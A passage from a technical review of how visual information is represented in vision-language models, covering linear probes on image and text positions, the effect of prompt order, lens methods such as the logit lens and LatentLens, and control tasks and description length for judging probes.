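The boundaries are approximate, and Yu and Lee elsewhere extend lexical integration to layer 13. They found a similar pattern in a newer LLaVA model built on LLaMA-3-8B. In Qwen2-VL-7B, only the first layer was insensitive to wording, and accuracy with the changed answer format rose from layer 10 to layer 20. Yu and Lee attribute the difference to the language model's architecture. That is plausible, but Qwen2-VL was the only model with a different architecture, and it also differs from the LLaVA models in training and image processing.

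A fall in accuracy here does not mean that information about the breed has disappeared. Suppose a new wording adds the same vector $\delta$ to the hidden state $h$ of every image. The score for breed $c$ becomes

$$w_c \cdot (h + \delta) + b_c = (w_c \cdot h + b_c) + w_c \cdot \delta.$$

The extra term is the same for every image, so it acts like a change in the probe's biases. If the term is large for one breed, the probe may assign most dogs to that breed. Yet the differences between hidden states are exactly the same as before, and a probe trained with the new wording would be just as accurate. Real changes are unlikely to be this uniform, but the experiment can't distinguish a shift of this kind from a loss of information. It measures where the wording of the question starts to alter the directions the probe uses.

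These probes read a text token, but their success also provides evidence about the visual tokens. Since all training prompts were identical, any information about the breed at the last position must have come from the image positions in earlier layers, directly or through other text positions. If the probe succeeds at layer 4, some visual tokens contained evidence of the breed at layer 3 or before. The visual tokens may still contain such evidence when the probe fails, because attention may not have carried it over yet.

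### Image positions near chance

Visual document understanding means answering questions about pages, charts and other images with text or layout. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B to predict the correct answers to yes-or-no questions about such images. At each layer, separate probes received the average of all image tokens, the average of the question's tokens, the average of both together, and the last token alone. Yes and no were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%.

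Across most models and tasks, the probe on image tokens stayed close to 50%. The probe on the last token usually did best, and its peak was often in an intermediate layer. For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Kawasaki and colleagues report these accuracies in percent:

| Task | Example of a question | Model's own answers | Last-token probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | Is the background black? | 68.0 | 92.8 |
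| Word recognition | Does the image say "Spencerlan"? | 54.4 | 79.8 |
| Page structure | Is the region in the red box a title? | 66.5 | 92.9 |
| Charts | Is pale green the lowest value? | 63.3 | 70.5 |

The gap between the last two columns probably overstates how much information the model typically encodes but does not express in its answers. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the 22% of samples that Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a smaller model of the same family, had answered wrongly. Those samples are likely to be hard for the larger model too, but the probe could adapt to them because it was trained on up to 100,000 of them.

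The wording of the questions may also have helped the probes. In word recognition, the false options were misreadings by the small model, and "Spencerlan" looks wrong even to someone who has not seen the image. A probe trained on the question without the image would show how much of the score this explains.

Kawasaki and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the weak result on image tokens: the image came before the question, and averaging may have diluted evidence from small regions. The first explanation is enough on its own, because the label depended on the question and, as Veikherman and colleagues note, image positions in most current VLMs cannot draw on a question that follows them.

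Take 1,000 invented pictures with black backgrounds. Half of them come with a question about whether the background is black, and half with a question about whether it is red. The correct answer is yes for 500 and no for 500. A probe on the image tokens could identify the background colour perfectly and still score 50%, because nothing in its input indicates which question will follow. More generally, if $x$ is the image and $z$ the correct answer, no probe on image tokens can exceed an accuracy of

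$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{P(z = \text{yes} \mid x),\; P(z = \text{no} \mid x)\}\big].$$

This limit is 50% only if yes and no are equally likely for each image, which balance over the whole dataset does not guarantee. If the answer were yes for 70% of the questions about images with black backgrounds, a probe could reach 70% on those images by recognising black and always answering yes. Such an imbalance might explain why image tokens did better than chance in a few settings.

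Averaging could still be a serious problem for other labels that depend on small details, such as a red box around a title on a full page or the one letter that differs between "Spencerlan" and "Spencerian". Kawasaki and colleagues averaged the raw hidden states, so visual tokens with very large norms would also dominate the result. But their experiment cannot show how much averaging matters, because the probe should score near chance with any kind of pooling, given the order of the prompt. Probing for a label that depends only on the image would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of prompt order. For example, a probe could predict whether the boxed region is a title, text, list, figure or table.

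The results of Fu and colleagues and Kawasaki and colleagues are therefore compatible. In the tasks with dots, the picture marks the points to compare, and the readout applies one fixed rule to every example, using the vectors at those points instead of an average over the image. Visual tokens computed without access to the question can contain the background colour, the shape of a letter and the position of a box without containing the answer.

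### Placing the question before the image

If prompt order explains the near-chance scores, probes on image positions should score higher when the question comes before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. Each image contained three coloured shapes, with no colour or shape repeated. The text before the image set a task, such as naming the shape above the green square. A linear probe took the concatenated visual tokens of one object and predicted whether that object was the one the task referred to.

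When the task came first, accuracy rose from near 50% in the early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers. Song and colleagues also trained probes on the same labels after replacing the task with one of three controls: no text, a description of the three objects, or a description of three objects not in the image. The accuracy of these probes stayed at 50% in every layer.

The controls help interpret the document study because they involved no averaging. The probes had every visual token of the object and still performed at chance, so a missing question is enough to produce that result. The controls also rule out a worry about overfitting. A probe with several tokens as input and only 1,000 training images can memorise a lot, but memorising would have helped the controls equally. Song and colleagues did not repeat the document tasks, and simple shapes are much easier than charts, so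 it is still unknown how well probes on image tokens would perform on those tasks with the question first.

Text before an image also changed how strongly visual tokens encoded an object's properties. Song and colleagues computed a direction for each colour and shape from images without preceding text. The direction for red, for example, was the average hidden state of red objects minus the average over all objects. They measured the components of an object's tokens along the directions for its own colour and shape. An instruction to focus on shape increased the shape component more than the colour component, and an instruction to focus on colour did the reverse. When a spatial question picked out one object, the components for its colour and shape grew in the late layers, several layers after a probe could first detect which object the question referred to. Components for colours and shapes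 absent from the image changed little.

A probe's score for colour may depend on the text before the image, so researchers comparing vision-language models should give each model the same preceding text, or none.

### Patches, objects and background

Probes on single tokens or token pairs show more about where a property is stored. In one picture, the pairwise probe of Li, Salehi and colleagues told two overlapping deer apart at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large and also linked separate visible regions of the same deer. A probe that linked only adjacent patches would have split that deer. The average accuracies given earlier are a better guide to typical performance than this one example, but some information about which patches belong together does exist before the language model receives the image. Probes on an encoder cannot show whether the language model preserves that information.

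*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on VLMs from the Qwen and Gemma families to predict an object's position relative to others. The probes were trained only on tokens covering the objects, but they also detected positional information in the surrounding background tokens. In the grids of shapes used for training, each object covered 2 by 2 tokens for Qwen2-VL-7B and 3 by 3 for Gemma 3 4B. The result was the same with photographs of real objects, where the training tokens came from inside the objects' bounding boxes.

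So a visual token on an empty part of the table may encode something about the arrangement of the cups around it. But a token's own location can give the probe a shortcut, as it does in street scenes. If the left-hand object always appears on the left side of the image, the probe may label background tokens there "left" too. The spread of this information to background tokens is convincing evidence about the objects only if the objects' order varies independently of those tokens' positions.

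### Where the visual information is

In VLMs that place the image first, properties that the image alone determines appear to remain readable at image positions through most of the language model. Fu and colleagues found this for four tasks, and the removal experiments of Neo and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that information about small objects is mostly in the tokens on and next to them. Information about spatial relations may extend further into the background. The evidence that information persists across layers is narrower than the evidence for where it is located, because it comes from similarity comparisons on four closely related VLMs.

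The answer to a question forms at text positions, mainly in the middle of the network. In the document study, accuracy at the last token was usually low at first and then rose steeply. Kawasaki and colleagues used these rises to divide the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B into three groups and fine-tuned each group separately. On visual attributes, training layers 13 to 43 raised the share of correct answers from 68.0% to 93.2%. Training the layers below them resulted in 65.8%, and training the layers above them resulted in 68.6%. The middle group contains nearly half of all layers, so part of its advantage may come from having more weights to train. But on this task, training the middle group worked slightly better than training all 64 layers (92.3%).

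Attention copies information from image positions to text positions without removing it from the image positions. When the last position picks up a dog's breed, the visual tokens on the dog do not change, so a probe could find the breed in both places. Good probe scores at the last position are therefore not evidence that the visual tokens have lost that information.

At each layer, attention passes information between positions using two vectors computed from each position's hidden state, a key and a value. The key determines how much attention the position receives, and the value is what other positions take from it. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the keys and values of image positions, even though the language model retrieves image information through them. A probe could detect a property in an image position's hidden state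 using a direction that the next layer's keys and values barely reflect. Little information about that property would then reach the text positions in that layer.

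## How lens methods read the same vectors

A lens describes a hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ by the words whose vectors match it best. The lenses used on visual tokens share this procedure and differ mainly in which vectors they search. The choice of vectors has a large effect. On the same hidden states, one lens returns fitting words for about two thirds of the patches and another for only about a quarter.

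### Scoring, ranking and describing

Krojer and colleagues write these lenses in a common form. A lens has a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of descriptions $d_j$, each paired with a reference vector $r_j$ of the same dimension as the hidden state, and a function $f$ that measures similarity. It describes $h_i^{(l)}$ in three steps:

1. Compute a score $s_j = f(h_i^{(l)}, r_j)$ for every reference vector.
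2. Select the $k$ reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their descriptions.

The logit lens uses the vocabulary items as descriptions and the rows of the unembedding matrix as reference vectors. Its score for item $t$ is an inner product:

$$s_t = W_U[t] \cdot h_i^{(l)}$$

A language model predicts the next word from the last-layer vector at a text position. The logit lens applies the same calculation to vectors from earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. It usually applies the model's final rescaling step first.

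The embedding lens also returns vocabulary items, but it compares the hidden state with the vectors that words have when they enter the language model. Its score is the cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their norms:

$$s_t = \frac{W_E[t] \cdot h_i^{(l)}}{\|W_E[t]\|\,\|h_i^{(l)}\|}$$

Fan and colleagues chose the $W_E$ lens to find out what the vision encoder and projector provide on their own. They argue that a word found with $W_U$ could get its meaning from the language model's own layers. But at layer 0, none of those layers has acted on the visual token yet, so both lenses read only the projector's output. A better reason to use $W_E$ there is that the language model's first layers learned to process vectors from $W_E$.

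LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced, takes its reference vectors from words in sentences. The researcher runs a large collection of sentences through the language model once and stores the hidden states. If $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ in sentence $j$ after layer $m$, the score is

$$s_{j,t,m} = \frac{r_{j,t}^{(m)} \cdot h_i^{(l)}}{\|r_{j,t}^{(m)}\|\,\|h_i^{(l)}\|}.$$

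The description is the sentence, with the matching word marked. The layers $l$ and $m$ can differ, so a visual token at layer 0 can match a word at layer 16. Krojer and colleagues built their collection from 2.99 million short phrases, such as "the door of a pickup truck", which people had written to describe regions of photographs in the Visual Genome dataset. They stored hidden states from eight layers and kept at most 20 per vocabulary item at each layer. A common item can have up to 160 reference vectors, compared with one row in $W_E$ and one in $W_U$.

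The inner product and the cosine can rank the same words differently. For example, with an invented hidden state (4, 3) and reference vectors (0.8, 0.6) for "clock" and (3, 0) for "photo", the inner products are 5 and 12, so "photo" comes first. The cosines are 1 and 0.8, so "clock" comes first. The inner product favours words whose reference vectors have large norms, regardless of what the image shows. The norm of the hidden state affects neither ranking, because doubling it doubles both inner products and leaves both cosines unchanged. The large norms of visual tokens can make a probe harder to train, but they do not change which words these lenses return.

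### A patch on a clock tower

Krojer and colleagues illustrate the three lenses with an image patch on a church tower. All three can start from the patch's same hidden state.

The logit lens multiplies a visual token's vector at a given layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and returns the vocabulary tokens that the language model would be most likely to produce next if it stopped at that layer. In the tower example, some of these tokens matched the picture at a late layer. The logit lens also often returned word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese characters.

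The embedding lens compares the hidden state with each row of $W_E$. It could return "clock" or "tower", but never a phrase that combines them. The row for "clocks" is the same whether the clocks are on a tower or a desk, so the lens cannot distinguish the two cases.

LatentLens's stored phrases include "stone tower with gold clocks". As the language model processes this phrase, attention brings information from the earlier words into the hidden state of "clocks", which then represents clocks on a stone tower. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state of "tower" contains nothing about clocks. Of the surrounding text, therefore, only the words before the matching word can help explain a match. For the tower patch, LatentLens found accurate neighbours at every layer, such as "large tower with clocks".

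Krojer and colleagues took 50 cases in which the best match fitted the image and compared, by hand, the matching word alone with the word in its phrase. The phrase gave a better description in 64% of cases, made no difference in 28% and was misleading in 8%. The stored text also helps when the match is only part of a word. For example, LatentLens can complete "elf" to "belfry".

The lenses also differed on a patch from an image of printed words, where LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". The model uses the rows of $W_U$ to predict the next word. "Potato" is a plausible word after "couch", but it describes the patch poorly.

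### The logit lens on LLaVA in 2024

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 to study a text-only GPT model. Researchers had no strong reason to expect it to work on visual tokens, because a VLM's training loss ignores the model's output at image positions.

Neo and colleagues found that the lens still worked to some extent. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, and chose images in which an object was roughly half as wide and a third as high as the picture. In the best layer for each image, the top-ranked word was the object's class for an average of 23.7% of the patches on the object, compared with only 6.5% on Qwen2-VL-2B. The best layer in LLaVA-1.5 was on average 25.7 out of 33, so the words appeared fairly late. Both percentages depend on choosing the best layer separately for each image, and using the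 same layer for every image could not have given higher ones.

Some of the decoded items were more specific than the class. On a patterned sweater, the logit lens returned "diam", probably the start of "diamond", and "cross". Others were harder to explain. In a picture of apples, some background patches gave numbers that might have been a count of the apples. When Neo and colleagues overwrote those visual tokens, the model's description of the picture stayed the same and the numbers still appeared. They suspect that the language model produces such numbers as a side effect of its processing.

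Neo and colleagues concluded that visual tokens gradually move towards words as the language model processes them. But the logit lens compares the vectors at every layer with vectors made for the last layer. A low score at layer 2 could mean that the visual token resembles no word, or that it resembles words as the language model represents them in layers before the output. A researcher needs reference vectors from other layers to tell these two cases apart.

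### How often the words fit the image

Krojer and colleagues compared the three lenses on 15 VLMs. They trained nine of these themselves, combining the language models OLMo-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2-7B with the vision encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. The other six were public models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each model, they took 100 random patches from 100 images and applied each lens at several layers.

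OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the results. It received the five best words from one lens and the image, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. It could mark a word as concrete (visible in the box), abstract (related to what is in the box) or global (present elsewhere in the image). A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words fit one of these categories. For LatentLens, GPT-5 saw only the matching words, without their phrases. This put the three lenses on equal terms and avoided a problem from earlier trials, in which GPT-5 had found far-fetched connections when it read whole sentences.

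To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with their majority verdict 84.4% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Based on these two figures, chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases. The judge is therefore usable for averages, though it disagreed with the human majority on nearly one case in six.

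Averaged over the 15 models and all layers tested, 68% of visual tokens counted as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens. With 100 patches, a share of 68% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so small differences between single layers may be sampling noise. LatentLens's lead over the other two lenses is much larger than that.

The averages don't show how results varied across layers and models. In the nine trained models, LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% at every layer. The embedding lens reached 34–62% in the models built on OLMo but less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. The logit lens was below 25% in the early layers of all nine, then rose to 60–80% near the end of the OLMo models. This is consistent with Neo and colleagues' earlier finding that late layers worked best.

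On the six public models, LatentLens again did best on average, but its results varied more. It reached 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. On two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it reached only 33–35%, and Krojer and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The test behind the 68% figure is lenient, since it allows five words and three ways for a word to fit. LatentLens also has an advantage over the other two lenses. Its stored phrases describe photographs, so it chooses from words that people use for pictures, while the other two search a vocabulary full of fragments and symbols. Two further experiments on OLMo-7B with CLIP help to assess this advantage.

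Krojer and colleagues saved the projector at several points during training. With the same phrases and judge, LatentLens found fitting words for only 12% of the visual tokens after 100 of the 12,000 training steps, but for 75% by step 6,000. The picture vocabulary and the generous judge therefore cannot produce a high score without a trained projector.

The other experiment replaced captioning with a task in which the model gave an object's location as either "top" or "bottom". The share of interpretable visual tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and none of the five best words were the same as before. The words that still counted as interpretable were mostly a few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". A score of 38% from such words suggests that some of the 68% also comes from descriptions that would suit many photographs.

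Retraining the same model with a different random seed hardly changed the percentage, but only about half of the five best words stayed the same. Most of the new words had similar meanings. Treating one retrieved phrase as the exact content of a patch would therefore be a mistake.

### A match with the middle layers

Because LatentLens stores hidden states from several layers, it also shows at which layer a word is most similar to a given visual token. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input usually resemble words in the middle layers more than words at the input, and they call this the Mid-Layer Leap.

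For OLMo-7B with SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of visual tokens at layer 0 were words from layer 8. From layer 8 onwards, visual tokens were most similar to words at their own layer. For Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the nearest words came from layer 16, whatever the visual token's layer. In all six public models, early visual tokens also matched words from a later layer, although in Qwen2-VL-7B that was only layer 4. Only layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and the last two before the output were stored, so layer 8 is the best match among these, and the true peak could be at layer 6 or 10.

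Visual tokens entering the language model may resemble word hidden states from several layers in because the vision encoder has already given them context from other patches. A word like "bank" has to pass through some of the language model's layers before its hidden state can reflect whether the sentence is about money or a river.

Krojer and colleagues also measured how much each vector changed inside the language model. For text tokens, the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its starting value often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. For visual tokens in the nine trained models, it often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers. But in Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model did change during training on images, the visual tokens' similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the layers.

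The two older lenses do poorly on early visual tokens because these tokens most closely match vectors from intermediate layers. The embedding lens compares them with word vectors from before any processing, and the logit lens compares them with vectors made for the end of processing. A few unusually large entries shared by all vectors can also make cosine similarity high, but Krojer and colleagues looked for this effect and found no systematic sign of it.

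Fan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the middle layers by training versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in which the visual tokens skipped the first layers and joined the text later. The original model averaged 52.7 points over four groups of benchmarks, compared with 53.3 for versions whose visual tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 for those whose visual tokens entered at layer 10. Processing visual tokens in the early layers seems to contribute little to performance, at least on these benchmarks.

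Fan and colleagues suggest that early layers change visual tokens little partly because these tokens have large norms. Each layer adds a vector to the hidden state, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. With the average norms given earlier for LLaVA-1.5, adding a vector of norm 1 can turn a visual token of norm 40 by at most 1.4 degrees, but it can turn a text embedding of norm 1.08 by up to 68 degrees. When Fan and colleagues scaled the visual tokens down to a hundredth of their size, the early layers changed them in much the same way as text, and the model understood images less well. This supports their explanation, but the model had been trained with the large norms, and such a drastic change might have hurt its performance for other reasons.

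### Sink, dead and alive tokens

LatentLens treats every visual token as describable, but Fan and colleagues found that roughly 40% of visual tokens are nearly the same in every image, and these may contain nothing to describe. They identified these tokens by grouping the projector's outputs for 10,000 COCO images by similarity, then used the embedding lens to see which words each group resembled. They divide the nearly unchanging tokens into sink tokens and dead tokens, and call the other 60% or so alive tokens.

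Some sink tokens originate in CLIP, where they have unusually large norms, and others attract a lot of attention inside the language model. Fan and colleagues averaged the CLIP sinks in each of 1,000 images, and the averages had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.99. The embedding lens matched the CLIP sinks to the word fragment "igh" and the other group to "jav". Neither fragment describes anything in a photograph, but both are useful for finding the same group in another image.

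Dead tokens make up about 30% of all visual tokens, but in every layer they together received less than 8% of the attention from text positions to the image. The embedding lens returned punctuation or parts of syllables for them.

The names suggest that the model needs only the alive tokens. Fan and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B by removing visual tokens at the input.

| Visual tokens removed | Average score |
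|---|---|
| None | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 53.7 |
| As many others as there are dead tokens, at random | 50.1 |

Almost all of the gain from removing dead tokens came from tasks that require locating an object in the picture. The random removal in the last row took away roughly half of the alive tokens, but the score fell by only 2.6 points. Alive tokens evidently repeat much of each other's information, as one would expect when a large object covers many patches.

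Fan and colleagues then measured how often the embedding lens identified an object. For every visual token inside the bounding box of a COCO object, they checked whether the annotated label was among the five vocabulary items most similar to the token. At the input, it was for about 2% of these tokens. The share rose over the next layers and stayed at about 10% after layer 7. Fan and colleagues describe the meaning of visual tokens as highly sparse.

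### Why 2% and 68% do not contradict each other

Fan and colleagues report that the embedding lens finds the right object for 2% of object tokens at the input. Krojer and colleagues report fitting words for 68% of visual tokens, and this share is about as high at the input as at later layers. Both results can be true because the two groups counted different things and compared the visual tokens with different vectors.

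Suppose a patch shows part of a clock face, its annotated label is "clock", and a lens returns "dial", "tower", "stone", "gold" and "roman". Fan and colleagues would count this as a failure and score it 0% because the exact label is missing. GPT-5 would probably classify "dial" as a concrete match, and "tower" as a global one if the tower were visible anywhere in the picture, so the same five words would score 100% on that measure.

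The reference vectors differ too. Fan and colleagues searched the rows of $W_E$, and Krojer and colleagues searched hidden states of words in phrases, mostly from the middle layers, where the nearest matches are. A visual token could be far from the row for "clock" in $W_E$ but close to the hidden state of "clocks" in a phrase about a tower.

The embedding lens results in the LatentLens study roughly separate the two effects. That lens used the same kind of reference vectors as Fan and colleagues, but GPT-5 judged its output, and it scored 32% on average. Accepting any related word instead of requiring the exact label therefore accounts for much of the difference. The remaining increase, from 32% to 68%, comes from changing the reference vectors and the words attached to them, since the models, images and judge were the same. This split is approximate because the two studies used different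 models and patches. Fan and colleagues counted every token inside a bounding box, and some of those patches show background that no lens should label as the object.

The finding that 60% of visual tokens are alive is harder to reconcile with the results of LatentLens. If the other 40% contain nothing about the particular image, a lens should find fitting words for at most about 60% of all visual tokens, except by luck or through generic words such as "background". LatentLens found fitting words for 55–62% of tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, which is consistent with this limit, but it exceeded the limit in many of the nine trained models. Those models use different encoders and projectors from LLaVA's, so they may have fewer dead tokens.

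The LatentLens data may also contain two groups of visual tokens. In the models that combined CLIP with LLaMA3-8B or Qwen2-7B, the distribution of cosine similarities between visual tokens and their nearest words had two peaks at layer 16, at about 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the lower peak could contain background patches. It could also contain dead tokens, but nobody appears to have checked whether the tokens in the lower peak are the dead ones.

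### Lenses built from derivatives

The newest lenses of 2026 correct for the layers that the logit lens skips. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for text. They measured how a small change to a hidden state at layer $l$ changes the final hidden states at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

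$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial h_t^{(l)}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_l$, applies the model's final rescaling and uses $W_U$ to score the vocabulary. If $J_l$ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. The averaging is meant to capture what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to say, rather than its effect in one sentence. The method needs example prompts but no labels. In its basic form it returns only single vocabulary items, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

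In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the J-lens to the vision encoder and to image positions in the language model. When they applied it directly to averaged visual tokens, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked near the top for almost every picture, so they subtracted the average hidden state of a set of ordinary photographs, which moved the object's name up the ranking. On 128 images of 32 kinds of object, the names became easier to read towards the end of Qwen3-VL-8B's vision encoder, harder at the start of the language model and easier again in its later layers. LatentLens showed no such drop at the input of the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, so the drop may come from the J-lens's weakness in early layers.

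The J-lens can also label single patches. In a kitchen scene, Huang and Wang labeled patches with the highest-scoring word from a short list, and "banana", "apple" and "cup" appeared on the right objects. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) similarly uses both the logit lens and a Jacobian lens to choose between "dog" and "grass" for each patch. With only two candidates, even a patch that shows neither gets one of the labels. Huang and Wang reduce this problem by leaving a patch blank if its best word ranks below 10,000 in the whole vocabulary.

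## What it means that a probe is external to the model

Critics call a probe external because it learns its weights from labels that people supply and the VLM never receives. The probe may respond to information that the VLM never uses, or it may compute part of the property itself. High accuracy therefore shows that the property can be decoded from the visual tokens, but not that the VLM itself represents and uses it.

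Researchers developed much of the case for and against this argument on text models between 2019 and 2021, before LLaVA existed. Some of their tests apply easily to visual tokens, and others need changes.

### Outside labels and unused information

Labels do shape a probe's weights, but so do the VLM's hidden states. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes the weight vector $w_c$ of a linear probe in proportion to

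$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\mathbb{1}[z_n = c] - p_c(h_n)\big)\, h_n,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[z_n = c]$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. A patch of car pulls $w_{\text{car}}$ towards its own hidden state, and a patch of road pushes it away. If the weights start at zero, the finished $w_{\text{car}}$ is a weighted sum of the VLM's hidden states, and the labels only determine the coefficients.

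The probe's directions are weighted sums of the model's own activations on the training patches, so the probe is less foreign to the model than the word "external" suggests. But this hardly restricts what the probe can detect. With several hundred thousand training patches in 4,096 dimensions, the sums can point in practically any direction, including directions that no later layer responds to.

Visual tokens probably contain much information that the VLM does not use. Each layer of the language model adds to the hidden state, so whatever the projector passes on, including by-products of the vision encoder's training, stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A probe with the right labels could still detect these by-products. On the six visual tasks of Fu and colleagues, simple readouts succeeded while the VLMs often answered near chance, which suggests that VLMs leave useful information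 unused too.

### Random labels as a test of the probe

It is harder to judge whether a probe has learned part of the task itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well the same probe learns meaningless labels. They studied part-of-speech tagging, labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb.

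The random tags have no connection to grammar, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe and an MLP probe to decide whether a word is a noun, then tests both on 1,000 words in new sentences. The linear probe gets 940 right with the real labels and 690 with the random ones, so its selectivity is 25 percentage points. The MLP gets 950 and 920 right, for a selectivity of 3 points. The MLP is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but it learned an arbitrary list of words almost as well as it learned nouns, so it could have learned the nouns as a list too. The linear probe was much worse at learning arbitrary lists, so its 94% is better evidence that the hidden states themselves separate nouns from other words.

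Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast in ELMo, a language model from 2018, using newspaper text with hand-assigned tags. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 intermediate units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 intermediate units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Cutting the MLP from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags, so most of its capacity was unnecessary for them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve the selectivity of MLPs.

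Selectivity can also change which layer scores higher. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a shortcut to predict its tag.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers. Random tags may also be easier to extract from some models than the selectivity test assumes, an objection made in *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its probe, which obtains the tags by prompting a language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. Selectivity would rank it worst of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper considers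 the explanation that the representations can contain what a probe needs to predict random tags, so accuracy on them may not come from the probe alone.

### Why patches need a different control

The control task works for words because they recur, so a probe that has memorised the random label for "dog" can apply it in a new sentence. Image patches almost never recur exactly, and visual tokens have no vocabulary to which random labels could be assigned.

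Giving every patch its own random label would not help, because nothing a probe memorised from the training images would apply to new ones. Every probe would score at chance on the control, so selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance, and a huge MLP would look as trustworthy as a linear probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still recommends selectivity as a baseline, describes a control task only as random labels for inputs, but for patches a researcher also has to decide what the labels attach to.

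Object classes are one candidate. With ADE20K, a researcher could assign each of the 150 classes at random to one of two groups and train a probe to predict the group, but this task is probably too easy. In $d$ dimensions, a linear probe with a bias can fit any two-way labelling of $d + 1$ points, provided they don't all lie in one hyperplane. For LLaVA-1.5, this is 4,097 points, far more than 150. If the hidden states form a tight cluster for each class, a linear probe can learn any grouping of the classes, and its selectivity will be low however well the VLM represents the real property.

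The same count helps to explain the ELMo results. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, and newspaper text contains many more distinct words than that, so a linear probe cannot memorise a random tag for each word. But the thousand most frequent words make up much of any text, which may be why the probe still reached 71.2%.

Grid positions are another candidate, because a probe on image tokens could predict a label from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind on text models, where the predicted outcome was more common at some positions than at others. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the hidden states at each position, which preserves each label's frequency there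 but breaks its link to individual hidden states. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

The shuffled control would suit street scenes well. Suppose 95% of the patches in the top row show sky. After shuffling, 95% of the labels in that row are still "sky", so a probe that only recovers the row can reach 95% accuracy there. If the real probe scores 96% on the top row, that is very little evidence that it recovers anything beyond position. Its score on the middle rows, where sky, buildings and trees are all common, would be more informative.

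A researcher could also group patches by their pixels into several thousand clusters of similar appearance and assign each cluster a random label. A patch from a new image would take the label of the nearest cluster. This is closest to the original idea, because similar patches recur even though identical ones do not. But the result would depend on how the researcher forms the clusters. A probe could easily recover clusters made from the hidden states of the layer under study.

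### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

Description length avoids much of this difficulty because it can compare layers or models on the real labels, without invented ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send someone the labels. The sender has the hidden states and their labels, and the receiver has only the hidden states. If the hidden states are well organised for the property, a simple rule lets the receiver predict most labels, so the message can be short.

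One way to count the bits is the online code. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has $t_1$ labels and costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label, where $K$ is the number of classes. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(z_n \mid h_n),$$

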